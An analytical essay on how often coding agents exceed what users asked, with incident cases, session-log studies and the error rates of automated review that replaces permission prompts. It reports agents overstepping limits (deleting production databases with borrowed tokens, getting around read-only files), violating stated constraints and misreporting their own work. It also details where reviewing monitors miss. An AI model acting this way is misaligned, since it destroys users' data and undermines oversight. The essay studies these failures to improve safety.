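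Prisma went further and announced, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), that version 8 would have no command for resetting a database and no shadow database, so the sequence that emptied the developer's 22 tables could not happen in the same way. Madden argues that these incidents are failures of the tools and not of the agents. This is convincing for the shadow database, where a comparison could erase live data, but less so for PocketOS, where the agent took a token from an unrelated file to delete something nobody had mentioned. The PocketOS agent had also avoided Railway's safer routes by sending a request directly. Both Madden and Railway were promoting their own products.

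Less is known about what users changed. Tassos said he probably wouldn't use Antigravity again. Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Developers on Reddit criticised the owner of the 48,218 files for having no remote backup. A backup would have limited the damage whatever the permission mode.

Yue's agent apologised and saved a new rule to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. That would help if the original instruction had dropped out of the conversation, because a saved rule can be loaded again. But the agent would still have to follow the rule, which could not itself block another deletion.

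## How often agents go beyond what users asked

Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents go beyond what users asked, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 public repositories and looked for every point where a developer objected to something the agent had done.

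### Objections in 20,574 coding sessions

Most of the sessions (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with a coding agent as files. Some developers publish these files with their code. The other 5,785 sessions came from an early version of SWE-chat. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60% took place in a code editor such as Cursor and the rest on the command line.

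GPT-5.4 read each whole session and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In a second pass, it discarded any episode that the conversation didn't support, which cut the list from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). To check for missed episodes, annotators rated the model's coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77.

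The model also sorted the episodes by kind, and its labels matched the experts' 84% of the time. An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column shows each count divided by the number of sessions.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 30 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 21 |
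| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 18 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 14 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 9 |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.2% | 8 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2 |

The sixth row is closest to overreach as defined here. At eight episodes per 100 sessions, a developer who runs five sessions a day would object to overreach about twice in a working week. Typically, the developer asks a question and the agent changes the code, or the developer asks for a small change and the agent also adds new infrastructure. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format even though the developer wanted landscape.

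Some constraint violations are also overreach, such as running a destructive command without authorisation, but others are not, such as asking for confirmation after the developer has said not to. The rate of overreach is between 8 and 38 episodes per 100 sessions, depending on how many of the violations count.

After a session with at least one of these episodes, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing another, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. Those probabilities imply that about 41% of sessions contain an objection of some kind (0.336 / (1 − 0.519 + 0.336)).

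#### How much harm the episodes did

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. In another 8.4%, the agent damaged the code or another part of the system in a way that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to reverse, which is about one in 1,900 sessions. In one of these, an agent's repeated changes to a login system destroyed user data. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as a cloud service, where restoring the code doesn't undo the damage.

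The 0.07% figure is uncertain because severity was the hardest thing to label. GPT-5.4 matched the experts on only 64% of severity labels, and the experts had agreed with each other on 71%. If one in 1,000 of the other episodes was in fact hard to reverse, the count would rise from 11 to 27. Tang and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, and the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% with both models. "Below 2%" is a safer figure to quote, though 2% of all the episodes would be more than 300.

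Developers also prevented some of the damage by objecting in time. The log included the resolution for 1,504 episodes (9.3%). In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself.

The data include an episode only if the developer objected, so they usually leave out mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained. The 91.5% figure therefore shows that agents rarely fix a problem unprompted once it has become bad enough for the developer to object, not that they almost never correct their own mistakes.

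#### The trend

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell by about 0.12, based on a fitted line (0.000264 a day). That is a large drop compared with the average of 0.132 in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. But command-line sessions also became more common. A complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by 0.081, or two-thirds of the drop, even if agents behaved no better in either setting. The switch was only partial, so better models or more skilled users probably account for a good part of the decline.

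Constraint violations grew as a share of episodes in both settings, while the share of self-initiated overreach fell. Violations may nevertheless have become less frequent. If the number of episodes per message halves while the share rises from 30% to 45%, violations per message fall by a quarter. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than obedience to a developer's rules, because tests can check code automatically. Their data can't confirm this, but it would explain why agents have improved faster at programming than at following restrictions.

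### Overreach that nobody objected to

A developer who dislikes an edit may undo it without telling the agent, which leaves no objection in the log. The same happens when nobody notices the problem until the session is over, or when an agent runs overnight unattended. The most destructive cases could also be missing because SpecStory stores its records inside the project, so an agent that wiped the project folder could have deleted the log as well.

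About 15% of the discarded records, or roughly 2,060, described an action that the developer hadn't requested but didn't complain about. Including them would more than double the 1,644 episodes of self-initiated overreach that Tang and colleagues kept. Many of these actions may have been welcome, like the call to the airport that most of Yan's participants approved. But GPT-5.4 had instructions to ignore such actions, so the 2,060 are only the ones it recorded anyway.

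Researchers can test agents in prepared situations instead of relying on complaints. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there. Most runs showed no overreach, but the rate varied enormously with the situation. Agents seldom used a colleague's credentials to finish a task, but when a file they needed to edit was read-only, they nearly always found a way around the restriction. A written rule against doing so stopped two of the three models completely and the third only partly.

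The wording of the request also affects how often agents overreach. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on harmless tasks. Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overreached in 17.1% of the same tasks when they removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026), which uses scenarios designed to provoke overreach, reports rates from 4.8% to 57.2% across different combinations of product and model.

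We can infer little about ordinary use from these percentages, because nobody knows how often users' requests resemble the tests. They do show that a single rate for an agent can be misleading, since a developer whose files are never locked could use the agent for months without seeing the behaviour that another developer sees every day.

### Irreversible actions

An objection comes too late for an irreversible action. The 0.8% of API actions that Anthropic classified as irreversible sounds like a small share, but it adds up over the thousands of actions an agent can take:

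| Actions taken | Expected irreversible actions at 0.8% |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 800 |

If a developer runs five sessions a day, with about four prompts per session and ten actions per prompt, the agent takes about 1,000 actions in a working week. If the API figure applied to that developer, eight of those actions would be irreversible.

Most of those eight would be actions the user wanted, such as sending an email the user had asked for. The number of harmful ones also depends on how often an irreversible action is a mistake, which Anthropic didn't measure. If one in 1,000 were a mistake, the developer would see one about every 125 weeks and might reasonably conclude that the agent is safe, but a company with 1,000 such developers would see eight a week.

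Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the average also masks large differences. If customer-service agents took a tenth of all actions but every irreversible one, their rate would be 8% and the rate for all other agents would be zero. Some of the apparent emails to customers may also never have reached anyone, because the sample probably includes security tests.

Claude judged each action from its context, so the 0.8% covers only actions that looked irreversible. The command that emptied a live database in July 2026 was supposed to compare two database structures, and a classifier could easily have labelled it harmless. The figure is therefore most likely to leave out the accidents that surprise users most.

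### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how often serious unrequested harm occurred under manual approval and under automated review. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

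Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. With automated review, the share was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Both figures cover only sessions that the safety system flagged as suspicious, so neither is a rate for ordinary sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions the system flags. If it flags one in 1,000, the 6.3% corresponds to about six harmful sessions in every 100,000, plus any it missed. If it flags one in 100, the number is 63.

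The comparison also depends on how often the system flags each kind of session. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 harmful automated ones (2.4% of 3,000), so automated review would come out slightly worse. The order reverses whenever the system flags automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if the system flags dangerous commands even after automated review has blocked them, because each block would add a harmless session to the flagged total. The system might equally flag manual sessions more often, which would make the real gap wider than the published one.

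The users weren't assigned at random either. Automated review didn't become the default until August, so people who used it in May and June did so because they or their employers had chosen it. They may have been more experienced, or better at isolating an agent from anything valuable. Their tasks probably differed too. Anthropic recommends that people review actions personally when they make high-stakes changes to production systems, and anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the work in which an error reaches severity 7. However, automated review also allows longer runs with more actions, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm in each session and would make automated review look more harmful in the comparison.

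Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. If each had 1,000, the counts would be 63 and 24, a gap that chance would be very unlikely to produce, but if each had 100, the counts would be about six and two, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The comparison does show that manual approval failed to prevent some serious unrequested harm, whether the user clicked "yes" or had an allow rule that covered the command. Anthropic could find out which arrangement is safer by randomly assigning willing users to one or the other and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

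### Collections of public reports

Public reports describe harm that session logs and vendors' statistics tend to miss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues (205), and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

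Of the 290 entries in the collection, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage.

Of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project folder. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Users usually noticed the harm at once, but 10% found out only later and 8% never did, typically because the agent had leaked a password or key without any visible sign. Users can't object in the session log to harm they haven't noticed, which supports the suspicion that Tang and colleagues undercount such cases.

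Of the losses whose reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% were at least partly permanent. This is far higher than the 0.07% in the session logs, mostly because people file a report when they have lost something that matters to them. The same selection affects the figures in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which screened 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and agents and confirmed 547 safety failures. It rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical severity, and 170 (31%) involved data loss. Because these are failures that people chose to report, the 31% is not an estimate of how often agents' mistakes destroy data.

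Incident collections also miss many cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assembled 695 incidents from two public databases. One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

#### Rising counts

Counts of incidents over time are even harder to interpret. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched 183,420 conversations shared on X and identified 698 incidents in which an AI system deceived its user, ignored instructions or did something similar. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but growth in use might, as Claude Code's user base doubled in about six weeks of that period.

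Reported loss-of-control incidents have kept rising. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, gives more than 300 for July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Without knowing the number of sessions in each month, we can't tell whether the increase means that agents got worse, that more people used them or that more people posted about them.

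Vendors' disclosures are useful for finding cases to investigate, but the number of cases depends on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't measure how often each company's models misbehave, since a company that published nothing would have a count of zero however its models behaved. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

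The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events, including vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone. Among the 336 events in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of the records for agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. However, almost all the records for agents that needed approval are vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations. Only two describe an accident or an attack in real use, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents. The difference therefore doesn't show that approval prevents most of the harm, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge whether a safeguard works.

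## Automated review in place of the user's approval

In 2026, several makers of coding agents stopped relying on users to read permission prompts. They turned instead to sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, and to automated review, in which a second AI model decides whether to allow actions that still need approval.

### How the products stopped asking

Anthropic moved furthest toward automated review. Its version, auto mode, first appears as a research preview in Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode for people who want to start a large task and walk away. At first only Team plan customers could use it, and they had to switch it on. Anthropic added it to the individual Pro plan in the week of 18 May.

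On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through another company's cloud service, still had to opt in, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's changelog, releases on 25 and 28 September then extended the default to every plan and provider, for sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The user or their employer can still set another mode.

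According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations whose accounts are configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Runs with no user present also start in Manual mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before it becomes the default in their organisations. This change brings automated review to many people who aren't programmers, but the data Anthropic published in support of auto mode come only from Claude Code.

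Cursor also made automated review its recommended default, on 29 May, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A week earlier it had retired the "Ask Every Time" mode for new users, although they can get the same behaviour by keeping the list of allowed actions empty.

OpenAI and GitHub have kept automated review optional. OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of the ChatGPT desktop app have to enable automated review in the settings before they can select it. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of Autopilot for Copilot, its coding agent, in which agents approve their own actions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now describes an "Assisted" level for Copilot, in which a model assesses the risk of each action. Users have to confirm a warning the first time they select this level.

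| Product | What a new user starts with | Automated review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Automated review | Default |
| Cursor | Automated review and a sandbox | Recommended default |
| Codex | A sandbox, with the user approving requests to leave it | Optional |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual approval | Optional |

### What a sandbox can replace

A sandbox replaces many small decisions with one decision about where the agent may work. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to programs the agent starts, such as a test runner, so nobody has to predict whether a command will reach beyond the permitted folders and connections.

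A sandbox could have prevented some of the reported losses. If a sandbox had confined Antigravity's commands to the photo-sorting project's folder, the command that emptied Tassos's drive could not have deleted anything outside that folder. At PocketOS, the agent had to contact Railway over the internet to delete the database. Cursor's sandbox now blocks network access by default, except to a list of domains that programmers commonly need, and Railway's isn't on the list. The agent could still have asked to send its request from outside the sandbox, but a person or a reviewing model would have had to approve it.

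Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Each new capability has to be configured, and work that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. This is a particular problem when agents operate software, which is a growing share of what Claude Code users delegate. An agent repairing a live database needs access to it, and a sandbox that allows that access no longer protects the database.

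Approval prompts are easiest to remove when an agent's whole machine is disposable. Cursor's cloud agents each run on a dedicated machine and never ask the user to approve an action.

### How automated review works

Automated review deals with actions that the sandbox and the user's standing rules leave undecided. In Claude Code, an action normally goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule that blocks an action still blocks it, and a rule that requires a prompt still produces one.
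2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. A second model judges most other actions, mainly shell commands and network access. It considers what the user asked for and whether the action is of a risky kind, such as mass deletion or a change to a live service.
4. Safe actions run. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
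5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex and Cursor work similarly. In Codex, the reviewing model handles only the requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. In Cursor, the agent can ask the user to approve a blocked action that it still judges sensible.

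These products are increasingly designed to handle the user being away. In March, a Claude Code run with no user present ended once it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt and blocks the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

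#### Consent and standing instructions

Anthropic instructs the reviewing model to be conservative when deciding whether the user authorised an action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

The model also enforces restrictions that the user states in conversation. If a user says to wait for their review before deploying, it blocks the deployment until they lift the restriction. A reviewer like this would probably have stopped the deletion at Replit, where Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze that no software enforced. A restriction stated in conversation is still less dependable than a blocking rule, because Anthropic warns that it can be lost when Claude Code compacts a long conversation. Summer Yue thinks her instruction to OpenClaw was lost in the same way.

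#### More checks for some users, fewer questions for all

For some users, auto mode adds oversight. When the mode starts, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, and restores them when the user leaves it. The reviewing model therefore checks commands that would have run unchecked in Manual mode. Between about a quarter and half of active command-line users had such a rule in June.

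Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill relies on them. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. So although auto mode is meant to remove permission prompts, it may also give users fewer chances to decide what they want.

Automated review also does little about the most common kind of overreach Tang and colleagues found, in which the agent changes code that nobody asked it to change. Edits inside the project mostly skip the review, so whoever checks the changes afterwards has to catch the unrequested ones.

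#### How often the user is still needed

The reviewing model rarely interrupts users. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex actions, the model approved 713 of the 720 requests that would otherwise have interrupted the user. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, which left three questions for the user. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction in interruptions at roughly 200-fold.

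Cursor reports that its reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% in the Codex snapshot, though the two products send different actions to review. About 7% of Cursor chats with automated review interrupt the user at least once. Vorwerck reports that at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block.

At these rates, users would have time for the longer, more informative prompts that worked best in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

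### The error rates published in March

In March, Anthropic published two main error rates for automated review in ordinary use. The review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' work, and it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overreaching actions.

A wrong block usually leads to only one retry, and a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions in a working week would see about four wrong blocks. Still, many of the reviewing model's blocks could be mistakes. If five actions in 1,000 are dangerous, the model stops about four of them and about four safe ones. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, about five blocks in six are mistakes. Users who get used to mistaken blocks might start overriding them by reflex, which would bring back approval fatigue on a smaller scale.

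The 17% is imprecise because the sample has only 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also can't show whether the model does better than Anthropic's employees, since some of the actions were included because an employee refused them.

The rate may be out of date as well, since Claude Code now uses a newer model for the reviews. In the August experiment with paid testers, automated review missed 11% of the dangerous commands. That isn't evidence of improvement, because those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, while the 52 actions came from agents that were trying to help and went too far.

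A fast check screens each action, and a slower check reviews whatever the fast one flags. Anthropic could have made the review stricter by using the fast check alone, which missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions. But that would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, or about 85 a week for the same developer. Adding the slower check removes nearly all of those false alarms but raises the miss rate to 17%, so that rate partly reflects a judgement about how many interruptions users will tolerate.

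In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A user who reads an approval prompt is better able to judge this because they know what they meant.

OpenAI's figures look somewhat better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewing model denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, though these may be more clear-cut than real ones. The model also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Users may have been wrong to approve some of the other 0.9%.

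### The dispute over replacing the user

In August, Anthropic argued that automated review is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", based mainly on the experiment in which the testers approved most of the dangerous commands and on its comparison of flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't argue that automated review beats a careful person, and in March it called automated review "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

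Another argument for automated review is that people get around approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to full access, write very broad rules or approve commands without understanding them. A quarter of Claude Code sessions in June started in bypass mode. Those sessions would otherwise have no review, so catching even 83% of overreaching actions is a large gain unless the user was already working in an isolated environment. This argument is stronger than the one from the experiment because it doesn't depend on how carefully the testers behaved.

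In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Five months later, auto mode became the default for everyone on three plans who hadn't chosen another mode. That presumably included some people outside the original audience, who had left Manual mode on because they read the prompts.

The day after Anthropic's August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that automated review is better than constant prompts but objected that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads than about accidents. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

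Automated review and Willison's proposal to limit the damage an agent can do complement each other. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, each with an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week, and one action in 100,000 is dangerous. That makes ten dangerous actions a week. People who approve as readily as Anthropic's testers would let through between eight and nine of them. Automated review that misses 11% would let through about one, which is far fewer but still more than 50 a year. Better review reduces that number, while a backup or a narrower access token limits the damage from each one that gets through. Such limits are harder to apply when the task itself requires access to something valuable.

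#### Careful users

Users lose protection by switching to automated review if they would have refused more than 83% of overreaching actions, the March figure for automated review. Even under the favourable conditions of Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action blocked only about 60%. Few developers probably exceed 83% over a day of routine prompts, but many might for the ten commands of a database migration.

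Users can combine automated review with their own approval. In Claude Code, they can write rules that require their approval for certain commands even in auto mode. In Cursor, they can write instructions in plain English, such as one to ask them before running any command that affects Amazon's cloud service.

Some of Anthropic's customers limit what their agents can do. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. But Vorwerck reports that the company's platform engineering manager configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, including ones that delete a folder and everything in it.

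### The claim of 25% more output

Anthropic also says that auto mode makes people more productive. It reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes proposed for a project. Anthropic doesn't say whether "ship" means that the changes were accepted or only proposed. It also doesn't say whether the comparison is with other users or with the same people before they adopted auto mode.

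If the comparison is with other users, the difference could arise even if auto mode has no effect. Suppose heavy users of Claude Code ship 20 pull requests a month and light users ship ten, whatever mode they use. If half of the adopters but only a fifth of the other users are heavy users, adopters average 15 pull requests and the others average 12, so adopters ship 25% more. This kind of selection is likely, because people who run agents all day have the most to gain from fewer prompts.

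If the comparison is with the same people's earlier work, new models could account for some of the increase. Pull request counts also don't measure useful work, since an agent can split the same change into smaller pieces. Auto mode may well save time, because nobody has to wait for approval, but the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

The change of default offers a better test. Team customers started in auto mode from 14 August, while most Enterprise customers did not until late September. Anthropic could compare how the number of accepted pull requests changed in the two groups during those six weeks, counting all developers whether or not they used auto mode. Any new model released to both groups would affect both, and developers would not have chosen which group they were in. The same comparison could show whether serious unrequested harm went up or down.

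### From choice to default

Since the default changed, new Claude Code users have had to opt in to approval prompts, which users previously had to opt out of. A session without prompts is therefore much weaker evidence of what its user wanted than it was before August.

The size of the effect depends on how many users keep the default. Suppose 30% of users would choose prompts under any default, 30% would choose to avoid them, and the other 40% never change the setting. Then 70% of users get prompts if Manual mode is the default, and 30% do if auto mode is. The share falls by 40 percentage points even though no one has changed their mind or come to trust the agent more.

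In this example, that drop would equal the share of users who keep the default. It would be harder to measure in practice because Anthropic didn't switch everyone. People who had set another default could keep it, and many of them were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The share who declined would be good evidence of how many people actively want to approve actions themselves, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published it.

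Some Cursor users switched to automated review without realising it. In June, Cursor's approval prompts included a pre-ticked box marked "Enable Auto-review", and anyone who approved a command without unticking it also turned on automated review for later commands. Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that this overrode a setting users had chosen deliberately. A Cursor staff member called the box "an intentional nudge" but conceded that it wasn't "clear enough on consent".

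Another user, in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, reported having to restore the old setting at least ten times and said that a command run without approval had deleted a database. The post doesn't give enough detail to verify the deletion. Cursor's staff replied that automated review is safer for most people, who "simply click Run on every command". Even if that is true, a count of Cursor users with automated review would include people who had tried to keep their approval prompts.

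Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users auto-approve more also can't be repeated in the same way, because those users started with approval prompts. New users start with almost none, so their rate of auto-approval has little room to rise. Changes in trust would have to show up as departures from the new default, such as switching to Manual mode after a bad experience or moving to bypass mode.

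Automated review may make the use of bypass mode easier to interpret. Until 2026, bypass mode was the simplest way to avoid interruptions, so choosing it didn't show that a user objected to safety checks. Automated review now removes most interruptions while keeping a check. If the share of sessions in bypass mode falls far below June's 25%, most of those users probably just wanted fewer prompts. If it stays near 25%, many of them work in isolated environments or accept the risk of having no reviewer.
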